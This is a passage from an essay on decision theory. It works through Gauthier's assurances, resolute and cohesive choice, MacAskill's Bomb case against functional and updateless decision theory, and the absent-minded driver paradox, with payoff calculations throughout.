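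The farmer with his crops in has also learned that he already has the help he wanted. Gauthier would say that this does not show that his plan went wrong. That is true, but the farmer cannot go back and withhold his assurance, just as he cannot go back and withhold his threat. It is not clear why comparing his situation with a past he can no longer choose should settle what he does, or why it should do so only when the plan has gone well.

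An assurance can also go badly. In another of Gauthier's examples, luck determines how much the farmer gains if he and his neighbour both help:

| What happens | Farmer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 5 | 9 |
| Both help, good luck (probability 0.8) | 8 | 10 |
| Both help, bad luck (probability 0.2) | 0 | 10 |
| Only the neighbour helps | 10 | 0 |

An unconditional assurance is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to the farmer, more than the 5 he gets alone. But if his luck is bad, honouring it leaves him with 0, so under Gauthier's rule he need not honour it. The neighbour can foresee this. An assurance that holds only in good luck is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, less than the 9 she gets by staying at home, so she does not help.

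The same rule does less harm to the passenger. If she cannot tell whether her driver could read her, she compares what she ends up with if she pays with what she could have expected without an assurance. An updateless passenger would make the same calculation, so she pays in the same cases. If she learns in town that he would have taken anyone, she may keep the money, just as she could with a driver who wore a reliable badge.

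Gauthier justifies the farmer in keeping his word by assessing policies instead of single assurances. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one price-cutter and still be better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliation. Similarly, the farmer should honour the unlucky assurance if it belongs to a policy that leaves him better off overall than he would have been without one. This justification does not extend to what Gauthier calls an *apocalyptic threat*, which is very likely to work but would ruin the person who made it if it failed and they carried it out. The ruin would outweigh everything the policy had gained, so carrying out the threat would not be rational, and a rational agent cannot sincerely make it.

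On Gauthier's view, a policy binds an agent in an unlucky case only if the case is not too unlucky. Counting a chance of benefit as itself a benefit might remove this limit, because even the unlucky agent had that chance. But someone whose apocalyptic threat failed also had an excellent chance of success, and it would be strange to tell him to ruin himself by carrying out the threat just because he had that chance.

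### Plans that nobody made

For Gauthier, an agent is constrained only by something she actually did or intended. Suppose the passenger was unconscious when the driver found her, so she gave no assurance, and he worked out from the letters in her bag that she would pay. Under Gauthier's rule, she may keep the fare unless she already had a policy that covered such cases.

Edward McClennen's *resolute choice* has the same gap. A resolute agent adopts a plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise now prefer something else. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, says that this commitment is hard to reconcile with the standard theory, which treats a rule as no more than a "maxim" for choice. He justifies resoluteness on the grounds that it can leave both the agent's earlier and later selves better off. A passenger who resolved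 in the desert to pay should therefore pay, since her later self is alive because of the resolution. If she learns that the driver would have taken anyone, her later self has gained nothing from the resolution, and the justification seems to no longer apply. If she was unconscious in the desert, she made no resolution that she could now carry out.

Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* prescribes the act that the agent would have bound herself to if she had been able to. Much as UDT ranks policies, it ranks strategies that cover every decision she might face, using the probabilities and values she started with. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. She needs no willpower, foresight, or earlier plan or commitment, so the unconscious passenger should pay as well.

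The theory has an evidential version, in which the agent treats following a strategy as evidence about the world, and a causal version, in which she treats it only as a cause. Both recommend paying the ordinary driver, because binding herself in the desert would have got her the lift. They may disagree when a predictor made its forecast before she was born. Meacham notes that a causal decision theorist who could bind herself would still take both of Newcomb's boxes in that case, since nothing she did could influence the forecast.

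Why should she care what would have seemed best before she knew anything? Meacham answers, much as Demski did about the sandwiches, that the best strategy already takes account of what she knows. He thinks the complaint that it is unreasonable to rank strategies by her initial beliefs assumes that standard decision theory is right about what is reasonable. He judges his own theory by whether it gives intuitively correct results. But it also implies that the woman who woke thirty years ago should cut off her leg, which is counterintuitive. Meacham admits another awkward result, that an alcoholic who expects to start drinking if she goes to a bar should go anyway, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

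Schwarz raises a doubt about tests of this kind, which compare an agent's acts with the plan she would pick if she could choose between whole plans. Someone who really had that choice might have been given worse options. If so, her plan may be a poor guide for someone who never had the choice.

### A general commitment

One recent proposal is to keep the advice of FDT and UDT but drop the claim that following it is rational. Everyone agrees that the passenger should commit herself in the desert to paying, if she can. On this proposal, people should therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to. FDT and UDT are then attempts to work out what this commitment covers. The passenger pays in town out of something like loyalty to her earlier self, and can admit that paying is irrational in the ordinary sense.

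This makes her behaviour easier to understand. People sometimes get up early because they told themselves to the night before. It also applies to the unconscious passenger, provided she made the general commitment before her journey.

A commitment that would have been good to make yesterday may not be worth making today. Someone who first hears of the proposal while standing at the cash machine gains nothing by committing to pay the driver who has just dropped her off. She can get all the remaining benefits from a commitment that covers only forecasts made from now on. FDT and UDT have no such starting date. A supporter of the proposal can reply that hardly anyone's earlier self has been forecast in enough detail for the date to matter, which is plausible for human beings.

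The proposal is harder to defend in unlucky cases. It requires the passenger to pay even if her driver would have taken anyone, as long as she cannot tell that he would have. If the commitment has removed her ability to refuse, she has no decision to make. If she can still refuse, she has to decide whether to keep the commitment, and refusing is the rational choice by the proposal's own account.

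## The Bomb case and what its agent can tell apart

In Bomb, a case from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a functional decision theorist sets off a bomb to save $100. The agent in the unlucky case loses his life, whereas a passenger who pays a driver for nothing loses $1,000. Whether the best policy really requires him to set off the bomb depends on what the predictor showed to her simulation of him, which the story doesn't specify.

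### Two open boxes

The agent has to take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. He can see a live bomb in Left, and if he takes that box he will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of him to predict which box he would take. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) forecasts. She left a note explaining that she forecast Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

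The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict his behaviour again. He therefore can't gain anything later by being known as someone who takes Left. It is unclear why $100 would matter to him, and *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* retells the story with some cleaning in place of the fee.

CDT and EDT both recommend Right. A functional decision theorist reasons that if his procedure returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation. The predictor would then have put no bomb in Left, and he could have taken that box for free. So he takes Left, and MacAskill says he does so "in the full knowledge" that he will burn. MacAskill finds this advice much less plausible than even the worst advice CDT or EDT gives.

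### The sum beforehand

Suppose the agent's life is worth v dollars to him. If he takes Left whatever he sees, he pays nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, and then he dies. This policy has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × v. If he takes Right whatever he sees, he pays $100. Always taking Left is therefore better when

10⁻²⁴ × v < 100, which means v < 10²⁶.

That is about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If his life is worth $1,000,000 to him, as the hitchhiker's was to her, always taking Left costs him 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average. Someone who had faced this problem every second since the universe began would have had less than a one in two million chance of ever getting a mistaken forecast.

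An agent who puts an infinite value on his life will take Right. But he will also have trouble crossing the street to collect $100, since that carries some risk of death.

### Crashed planes and lost bets

Vaniver, a commenter on MacAskill's essay who defends FDT, compares the objection to calling people stupid because they boarded a plane that crashed. We should judge those passengers by what they knew when they boarded. Demski similarly compares it to betting. An excellent strategy can still lose sometimes, and a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour can't conclude that he bet badly.

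Said Achmiz, who has argued with defenders of FDT on LessWrong, accepts this reasoning for a different problem, in which the agent chooses before the boxes are opened. Left would then be a very good gamble, with better odds than people accept whenever they cross a road. But this agent has already seen the bomb, so taking Left to save $100 means certain death rather than a tiny risk of it.

Achmiz's answer seems right about both comparisons. The passengers did not know that their plane would crash, and the gambler cannot take back his stake. The agent is more like a traveller at the gate who can see that the wing is on fire, and even people who think flying is safe would not tell that traveller to board.

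Vaniver gives another example that fits Bomb better. A predictor offers someone a bet on a fair coin. He gets $2 if he wins and owes $1 if he loses. Neither side can force the other to pay, and the predictor will pay only if she expects that he would have paid her if he had lost. He loses. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, he should keep his dollar, but if he is someone who would keep it, the predictor would not have paid him the $2 if he had won. Being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet, and being unwilling is worth nothing.

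Here the loser knows that he has lost and can still avoid paying, just as the agent in Bomb can still avoid the explosion. This makes the comparison fairer than the crash but less persuasive, because someone who thinks the hitchhiker should keep her fare will also think the loser should keep his dollar.

Demski traces the disagreement to what each side counts as the decision problem. If we removed the predictor and left only the choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, CDT and EDT would treat this as the same problem, because the agent's options and their results are unchanged. FDT would treat it as a completely different problem and would recommend Right.

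### If the simulation saw an empty box

The calculation made beforehand compared only two policies, always taking Left and always taking Right. But the boxes are open, so the agent can choose differently depending on whether Left is empty or has a bomb in it, which gives him four policies. Wei Dai points out in a comment on MacAskill's essay that we aren't told whether the simulation saw a bomb in Left.

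Suppose it saw an empty Left box. The predictor's error rate then has to be the rate at which she gets the agent's response to an empty box wrong. For an agent who takes Left when it is empty and Right when it has a bomb in it, events go as follows:

1. The simulation sees an empty Left box and takes it.
2. The predictor almost always forecasts Left correctly and puts no bomb there. The agent finds the box empty, takes it, and pays nothing.
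3. Once in 10²⁴ times, she wrongly forecasts Right and puts a bomb in Left. The agent sees the bomb, takes Right, and pays $100.

This policy has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × $100 = 10⁻²² dollars. Always taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁸ dollars, or 10,000 times as much, because the agent then dies whenever the predictor makes a mistake. An updateless agent who sees the bomb therefore takes Right, as MacAskill thinks he should.

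So does a functional decision theorist. The simulation computed his response to an empty box, which is a different output of his procedure from his response to a bomb. If he imagines changing only the latter output to Left, the forecast stays the same and he burns. MacAskill's explanation of why FDT recommends Left therefore doesn't work if the simulated agent saw an empty box.

The agent can tell the unlucky case apart from the others, so his policy can include a cheap response to it. The hitchhiker was in the same position when non-reading drivers wore reliable badges. (The mistaken forecast does come true in a way, since the bomb makes him take Right.)

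### If the simulation saw a bomb

Now suppose the predictor showed the simulation a bomb in Left, before she had decided whether to put a real one there. Everything depends on how the agent responds to a bomb:

1. If he would take Right, so does the simulation. The predictor puts a bomb in Left, and he pays $100.
2. If he would take Left, so does the simulation. The predictor leaves the box empty, and he can take it for free.
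3. Once in 10²⁴ times, she makes a mistake about an agent who would take Left. He finds a real bomb and, if he follows his policy, burns to death.

The agent and the simulation see the same thing, so one response has to serve for both. He can't have the simulation take Left while he takes Right himself. The expected costs of the four policies, in dollars and with his life worth $1,000,000, are:

| Policy | Simulation saw an empty box | Simulation saw a bomb |
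|---|---|---|
| Left either way | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Left if empty, Right if there is a bomb | 10⁻²² | about 100 |
| Right either way | 100 | 100 |
| Right if empty, Left if there is a bomb | about 1,000,000 | about 100 |

Taking Right only when there is a bomb is the best policy in the first column, but it costs about $100 in the second. There, the simulated agent sees a bomb and takes Right, so the predictor puts a real bomb in the box. The best policy in the second column is to take Left whether or not there is a bomb, so an updateless agent who sees a real bomb takes Left and dies.

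MacAskill seems to have this version in mind, because he assumes that the simulation would produce the same output as the agent. If so, the conflict is real, because the agent should take Left if we judge the choice beforehand but Right if we judge it by what he knows when he chooses.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares disputes like this to the question of whether to pay a blackmailer. A predictor who plants a bomb only for people who would pay to avoid it behaves much like a blackmailer who picks victims who will pay. The bombs go to people who would take Right and almost never to people who would take Left.

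For this reason, the rarity of the case can't settle what the agent should do. How often the case arises depends on what he would do in it. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* correctly emphasises that someone who takes Left will virtually never see the bomb. However, someone who takes Right will see it nearly every time.

A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* explains why a response to a bomb matters even if there is almost never a bomb. The commenter compares a policy to a computer program, which may have a definite output for an input that nobody ever gives it. A predictor can work out that output without waiting for the input. Achmiz objects that a program nobody runs returns nothing, and that whatever is happening to him is real. The commenter is right about programs, and a predictor could use such facts to make forecasts. But Achmiz is right that an agent facing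 a bomb can't treat it as an input that never arrived.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* reports that defenders of FDT have given two answers to what that agent would achieve by taking Left. Sometimes they say that if he took Left there would be no bomb, which seems to involve changing the past. At other times they say that he is in the one reality where the predictor made a mistake, and that by taking Left he spares 999,999,999,999,999,999,999,999 other versions of himself the cleaning. But he has no reason to think these other versions exist.

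The calculation made beforehand does not depend on either answer, since it uses only the probabilities of different outcomes under each policy. But it does not explain why someone who can see the bomb should still use those probabilities. For that, defenders of Left have to rely on their general arguments for judging policies beforehand, and those arguments are especially hard to accept in this case.

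### A note about what its reader will do

If the agent may find no note from the predictor, a note forecasting Left or a note forecasting Right, and can choose Left or Right in each case, he has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* points out that one policy is to do the opposite of what the note forecasts. If the predictor always left an honest note about what its reader would do, she would be wrong about this agent every time. So she can't both leave honest notes for everyone and make only one mistake in 10²⁴ forecasts about agents of every kind.

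Another reader has suggested a repair to the story. The predictor first simulates the agent with a bomb in Left and a note predicting Right. If the simulated agent takes Right, she leaves the real agent the same bomb and note. If it takes Left, she runs a second simulation without a note and uses that result. An agent who would take Left both times then finds the bomb and the note only when the predictor has made a mistake. This makes the story coherent, and the best policy still includes taking Left on seeing the bomb.

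An agent might also be unsure whether the simulation saw a bomb or an empty box. If he values his life at $1,000,000, a policy of taking Left when there is a bomb adds only about 10⁻¹⁸ dollars to his expected cost if the simulation saw an empty box, and saves him about $100 if it saw a bomb. That policy is therefore better unless the probability that the simulation saw a bomb is below about 1 in 10²⁰. Wei Dai's distinction makes the two sides agree only if the agent is almost perfectly certain that the simulation saw an empty box.

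This result takes the stated error rate at face value, which a real person would have good reason to doubt.

### Might the agent be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* rejects MacAskill's claim that the agent takes Left knowing he will burn. If the simulation sees what the agent sees, he can't tell whether he is the real agent or the simulation. If the simulation takes Left, nobody burns, and the real agent finds an empty box.

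The post compares the agent to someone who wakes up in one of two identical white rooms, chosen by a fair coin toss. She may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so she should take it. Telling her to leave the box if the coin landed tails would be useless, because she doesn't know how it landed. According to the post, telling the agent what to do if the bomb is real is similarly useless.

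As in the leg case, this argument might persuade someone who rejects updateless decision theory. But how confident should the agent be that he is the simulation?

Some defenders of Left say the agent should be almost certain that he is the simulation. That is right if he is going to take Left, because the simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent sees one only once in 10²⁴ times. But if he is going to take Right, the real agent nearly always sees a bomb too. The same world then contains two predicaments that look exactly alike, so under Elga's rule of equal credence he should be about 50% confident that he is the simulation.

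Suppose he follows CDT, cares about the real agent as much as he would about himself, and expects to take Right. If he is the simulation, switching to Left would save the real agent $100. If he is the real agent, switching would kill him, which is $999,900 worse than paying the fee. Left is better only if he is more than 99.99% sure that he is the simulation, and he is only 50% sure. So he takes Right, as he expected.

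But if he expects to take Left, he is almost certain that he is the simulation, which makes Left the better choice. Each expectation supports itself, and the argument gives him no way to choose between them. An evidential decision theorist with the same concerns would take Left, because taking Left is very strong evidence of being the simulation. The argument therefore supports Left much more strongly under EDT than under CDT.

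Bentham's Bulldog objects, as he did in the leg case, that the simulation need not be conscious. One reader replied that a person could roughly predict what Bentham's Bulldog will do by imagining how he thinks, and that the imagined Bentham's Bulldog would wrongly insist that he was conscious.

This reply shows that a predictor can include the thought "I am conscious" in her model, but not that the real man should doubt the thought when he has it. An imagined man has no experiences and so no evidence, whereas Dr. Evil's duplicate was a conscious person with the same apparent memories. Defenders of the simulation argument could respond that any sufficiently accurate model of a person must be conscious, but that claim is controversial and they would need to argue for it.

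They would also need the predictor to have run a simulation. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* suggests that she might instead have examined the agent's brain and worked out what he would do on seeing a bomb. In that case, he could not be a simulation. The costs in the table would be the same, and taking Left would still be the best policy to choose beforehand. So an updateless agent does not need to wonder whether he is a simulation, but someone who takes Left only because he might be one should take Right once he learns that there was no simulation.

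The other objection is that the agent, even if he may be the simulation, might not care about the real agent. Wei Dai imagines him reasoning selfishly. If he is the simulation, he will stop existing as soon as he chooses, so his choice makes no difference to him. If he is real, taking Left will kill him. He should therefore take Right, however confident he is that he is the simulation.

UDT cannot recommend this, because it assigns values to complete histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is "me". An updateless agent therefore has to care what happens to its copies. Wei Dai accepts that this is a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly do care about themselves selfishly. He is less worried about AI systems, because he sees no sense in building them with selfish values.

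A reader replied that before opening his eyes, even the selfish agent would have wanted to bind himself to taking Left. Wei Dai agreed, but pointed out that the agent could answer that he had not bound himself and that, given what he cares about, he should now take Right. Wei Dai was not sure how to respond to that answer without showing that something is wrong with caring about oneself in that way.

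## The absent-minded driver

Prior evaluation and evaluation at the time of choice agree if nobody reacts to the agent's policy and the agent forgets nothing. The first condition fails for the hitchhiker, the blackmailer's victim and the man in Bomb, because somebody forecasts what they will do. When the agent merely forgets, only the second condition fails.

This makes forgetting a useful test. If the best policy still requires acts that look wrong at the time, predictors are not the only cause of the problem.

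### Two identical exits

In the example that Piccione and Rubinstein made famous, a man sits in a bar and plans his drive home. To get home, he has to take the second exit off the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. He is absent-minded and knows it. When he comes to an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one, so both exits belong to one information set.

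If he always leaves, he ends up in the disastrous area. If he always continues, he ends up in the motel. No fixed policy gets him home, but a coin might. If he continues with probability p at any exit he reaches, his expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

If the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit to decide whether to continue, his expected payoff is 1.25, more than the 1 he gets by always driving on to the motel. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p². The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, which gives the highest expected payoff, 4/3. As with O'Leary in the trunk of his car, the coin helps only because the driver tosses it again each time.

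### The plan seen from an exit

Suppose first that he has no coin, so he plans always to continue. When he comes to an exit, he gives each exit a probability of 1/2, because he knows his plan takes him past both. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth only 1. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit.

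A driver who acts on this reasoning would have left at the first exit, so he must now be at the first exit and ought to continue. But if he would always continue, he might be at the second exit and ought to leave. Piccione and Rubinstein describe this as a conflict between two principles. One is to stick to the best plan unless one's information or preferences change. The other is to maximise expected payoff at every moment, given one's beliefs.

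Letting him choose at random does not obviously help. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. In nine typical trips, he ends up in the disastrous area three times, at home twice and in the motel four times. He reaches the first exit nine times and the second six times. If his confidence matches these long-run frequencies, then at any exit he assigns a probability of 9/15, or 3/5, to being at the first.

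Suppose he now considers new odds p, for this exit and any later one. Their value is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which peaks at p = 1/3 with a value of 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6, so he would rather switch. But a driver who continued one time in three at every exit would average only 1 per trip. The only odds he would not want to revise in this way are 4/9, and they average about 1.19.

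### Changing one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any inconsistency. In their view, he can determine only what he does at the exit where he is, although he expects to reason the same way at the other. They argue that the calculation that led to 1/3 wrongly treats his choice at one exit as determining what he does at both.

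He should therefore hold the odds at the other exit fixed at 2/3 and compare his two acts at this one. If he leaves, he gets 4 if this is the second exit and nothing if it is the first:

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

If he continues and this is the first exit, he will reach the second, where he leaves one time in three:

3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

Neither act is better, so he has no reason to change the odds he chose in the bar. The same test rejects every other policy:

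| Chance of continuing | Confidence that this is the first exit | Leaving is worth | Continuing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

This agreement arises because, when the driver asks whether to change his action at one exit, he is in effect checking whether a slightly different probability of continuing would improve his policy. If he continues with probability p, continuing at an exit is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving. The numerator is the slope of the policy's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², and the denominator is the average number of exits he reaches on a trip. At the best p the slope is zero, so he is indifferent between continuing and leaving.

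It may still seem odd that the driver expects 1.6 on reaching an exit but only 4/3 in the bar. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip before he set out, but would refuse it at the first exit. The two figures differ because one is an average per trip and the other an average per exit reached. The nine trips pay 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12, or 4/3 per trip. If we list each trip's payoff once for every exit the driver reaches, the trips to his home and to the motel count twice, and the total is 24 over 15 exits, or 1.6 per exit.

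*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows the same effect with a passenger who does not choose the route. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. Before the trip and at each exit the car reaches, the passenger can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. Before the trip, the chance of this is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an exit, he is 2/3 sure that it is the first, so the chance is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and the ticket gains about $3 on average.

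The driver should refuse the ticket at the start and buy it at an exit, even though he knew from the start that he would reach one. A ticket bought at the first exit is as bad as one bought at the start, but he can't tell the exits apart, and the tickets he buys at the second exit are good enough to make up for it. Buying at every exit earns him $5 per trip on average. So a person's probabilities can change without his learning anything new or making a mistake.

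### What the driver controls

Several other economists replied to the puzzle, and most also concluded that the driver should continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, observe that these replies relied on quite different assumptions. Itzhak Gilboa, for example, treats the driver as two agents who are equally likely to reach the highway first, each taking the other's choice as given. One agent can then always leave while the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. A single driver can't achieve that average because he can't give himself different instructions for the two exits.

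Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves proposed a version of the one-exit-at-a-time approach and proved that the best policy always passes its test. They object only to treating it as the one correct approach. Aumann and his colleagues thought it would take a "mysterious psychic process" for the driver at one exit to control what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it would be just as mysterious if changing his mind at one exit gave no evidence of what he will do at an identical one.

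In another version of the problem, the driver does have the disputed power. At each exit, a computer program sets his odds of continuing, then prompts him to type Y to keep the program or N to erase it. If he types N, a simpler program takes over and uses different odds at this exit and every later one. Suppose the original program uses the best odds, a 2/3 chance of continuing, and the replacement would use 1/3. If the driver thinks he would have typed Y at an earlier exit, his expected payoff is 1.6 from typing Y and 1.8 from typing N.

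Typing N is a bad policy, because a driver who always does it will do it at the first exit and average 1 per trip. So the act that looks best at the time conflicts with the best policy, even though there is no predictor. But to get 1.8, the driver has to believe something strange, that he would have kept the program at an earlier exit and yet has good reason to erase it at this one, although everything he could consult is the same at both. If the reasoning is good now, it would have been good at the earlier exit too, and he would not be facing the choice at a second one.

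Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, objects to the analysis by Aumann and his colleagues. If the driver assumes he will use the optimal probability of 2/3 at the other exit, he expects 1.6 whether he leaves or drives on, so he has no reason to toss the coin rather than simply leave. He will be just as indifferent at the other exit, so Schwarz asks how he can be sure he will use 2/3 there. If he is not sure, the calculation that left him indifferent no longer applies.

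The natural answer is that the driver remembers deciding on 2/3 in the bar and has no reason to do anything else. Aumann and his colleagues say something similar, that an absent-minded driver can coordinate with himself only while he is still planning. This seems adequate, but it means that the driver chose the best policy earlier, by prior evaluation, and that their test at the exit only allows it.

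Schwarz's draft paper also claims that the approach fails if the first exit leads to a motel too, making the payoffs 1, 4 and 1. This seems to be a slip. The best policy is then to continue half the time, which makes the driver 2/3 sure that he is at the first exit. Leaving is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2, so the test works as before.

### Counting trips instead of exits

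Schwarz's own solution changes what the driver believes. It draws on the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, in which experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. *Thirders* say 1/3, because on average one in three wakings follows heads. *Halfers* say 1/2, because she knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin.

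The driver who was 3/5 sure of being at the first exit reasoned like a thirder, by counting exits. A halfer counts trips instead, and since every trip includes an exit, reaching one gives him no evidence about which kind of trip he is on. He still gives probability 3/9 to ending in the disastrous area, 2/9 to getting home and 4/9 to the motel. The trips to home and the motel reach both exits, so he divides the probability of each equally between the two. This makes him 3/9 + 1/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 sure that he is at the first exit.

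Schwarz also assumes that the driver picks the same odds at every exit he reaches. An evidential decision theorist accepts this because the driver's choice at one exit is excellent evidence of his choice at the other. On this assumption, if he continues with probability b, his expected payoff at an exit is 4b − 3b², the same as it was in the bar, so the same policy is still best.

By contrast, a thirder who follows EDT maximizes the average payoff per exit he reaches, which is (8b − 6b²)/(1 + b). This peaks at about 1.67, when b, his probability of continuing, is about 0.53. But this policy averages about 1.28 per trip, against 1.33 for the best one. His beliefs already give extra weight to trips on which he reaches both exits, and he then credits his choice with its effects at both, so those trips get more weight than they should.

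Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, nonetheless defend continuing with probability 0.53, and claim that no other answer protects the driver against a series of bets sure to lose him money. Their argument is a reason to hesitate before calling 0.53 a mistake, but choosing it still lowers his expected payoff by about 0.06 per trip, by the standard he used in the bar.

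The halfer's beliefs also have a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose the driver learns that he is at the first exit and is about to toss a coin with a 2/3 chance of landing on "continue". By Schwarz's formula, he should be only 1/2 confident that it will land that way, even though he knows the coin's bias and hasn't tossed it yet. Schwarz takes the driver's case to favour halfers over thirders, but Aumann and his colleagues have shown that a thirder can also keep to the best policy, as long as he thinks of himself as choosing for one exit at a time.

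### Which beliefs go with which theory

A pair of bets shows why beliefs and decision theories have to match. Suppose a fair coin sends the driver down either a short road with one exit or a long road with two. He drives past every exit, and all the exits look alike. At each one, somebody offers him the same bet, which wins him $1.10 on the short road and loses him $1 on the long road. If he always accepts, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, for an average loss of 45 cents per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein use this bet to show that halfers can lose money.

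A second bet costs him $3 on the short road and pays him $1 at each exit on the long one, so always accepting it loses an average of 50 cents per trip. A good method for judging the bets at an exit should therefore lead him to reject both. A causal decision theorist counts only the bet in front of him, while an evidential decision theorist assumes that if he accepts this one, he accepts at every exit.

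| Beliefs and theory | Value of Piccione and Rubinstein's bet | Value of the second bet |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer with EDT | −$0.45 | −$0.50 |
| Thirder with CDT | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Halfer with CDT | **+$0.05** | −$1.00 |
| Thirder with EDT | −$0.97 | **+$0.33** |

The halfer with EDT calculates the average result per trip exactly. The thirder with CDT calculates the average per exit. A trip has 1.5 exits on average, so the thirder's figures are two-thirds as large, but they always have the right sign. The other two drivers each accept a losing bet. The halfer with CDT gives the long road too little weight, because he gives it no extra probability and ignores his loss at its other exit. The thirder with EDT gives the long road too much weight.

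*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies the same two pairings as general tests of a policy, one combining EDT with a version of halfing and the other combining CDT with a generalised form of thirding. A policy passes a test if an agent who follows it would never prefer to switch to another act when she reconsiders at any one information set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that, for any forgetful agent acting alone, the best policy passes the EDT test, and any policy that passes the EDT test also passes the CDT test.

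The driver's case differs from the hitchhiker and Bomb, where the best policy required an act that a causal decision theorist would reject when the time came. Forgetting alone never creates this conflict for an agent who pairs CDT with the right beliefs and changes one act at a time. A third of the driver's trips still end in the disastrous area, but he never has to do something at an exit that he expects to be worse than the alternative.

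The wrong pairings can leave the driver with no stable choice, as well as misjudging bets. Suppose a halfer uses CDT and treats his probability of continuing at the other exit as fixed. On Schwarz's figures, he should continue for certain if he expects to continue less than about 74% of the time, and leave for certain if he expects to continue more often. No probability in between satisfies him. Schwarz's *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* notes that this is unusual. On one reading of the driver's case, whatever he decides makes another choice look better, even if he is allowed to decide by tossing coins. Schwarz's later paper, *Lost memories and useless coins*, reports that each of the four pairings leads to a different solution.

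### A stable policy that does worse

The best policy passes these tests, but a bad one may pass them too. Suppose someone asks a woman the same question twice, and by the second time she has forgotten the first. Each time, she can answer A or B. She gets $3 if she answers B both times, $1 if she answers A both times, and nothing if her answers differ. Her best policy is always to answer B.

Now suppose her policy is always to answer A. When she hears the question, she expects her other answer to be A, so she expects $1 if she says A and nothing if she says B just this once. A causal decision theorist who thinks about one answer at a time will therefore stick with A. She finds no fault with either of her two answers, but she gets $2 less than she could have had.

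If she answers B with probability q, her expected payoff is 3q² + (1 − q)², which is 1 when q is 0, falls to 0.75 when q is 1/4, and then rises to 3 when q is 1. The causal test fails here because it depends only on the slope at her current policy, and from "always A" every small step towards B lowers her expected payoff. The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², has a single peak, so the same test led him to the best policy.

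An evidential decision theorist does better here because she assumes that if she says B now, she says B both times. She therefore compares $3 with $1 and switches. More generally, if all of an agent's decisions fall in one information set, only the best policies pass the evidential test. Tewolde and colleagues give another example in which the two tests give different results. A driver gets 6 if he continues twice and leaves at the third of three identical exits, and nothing otherwise. "Always leave" earns nothing, but it passes the causal test because continuing just once would only take him to the second exit. It fails the evidential test because tossing a fair coin at each exit would earn him an average of 6 × 1/8 = 0.75.

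But the evidential test fails too if we print one of the woman's questions on blue paper and the other on yellow. She can then tell which question she is answering, although she has still forgotten her first answer. If she changes her answer to one question, her answer to the other no longer changes with it, so "always A" passes both tests. Tewolde and colleagues describe a case of this kind with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0. They point out that the inferior policy still passes if the 2 is replaced with any larger number.

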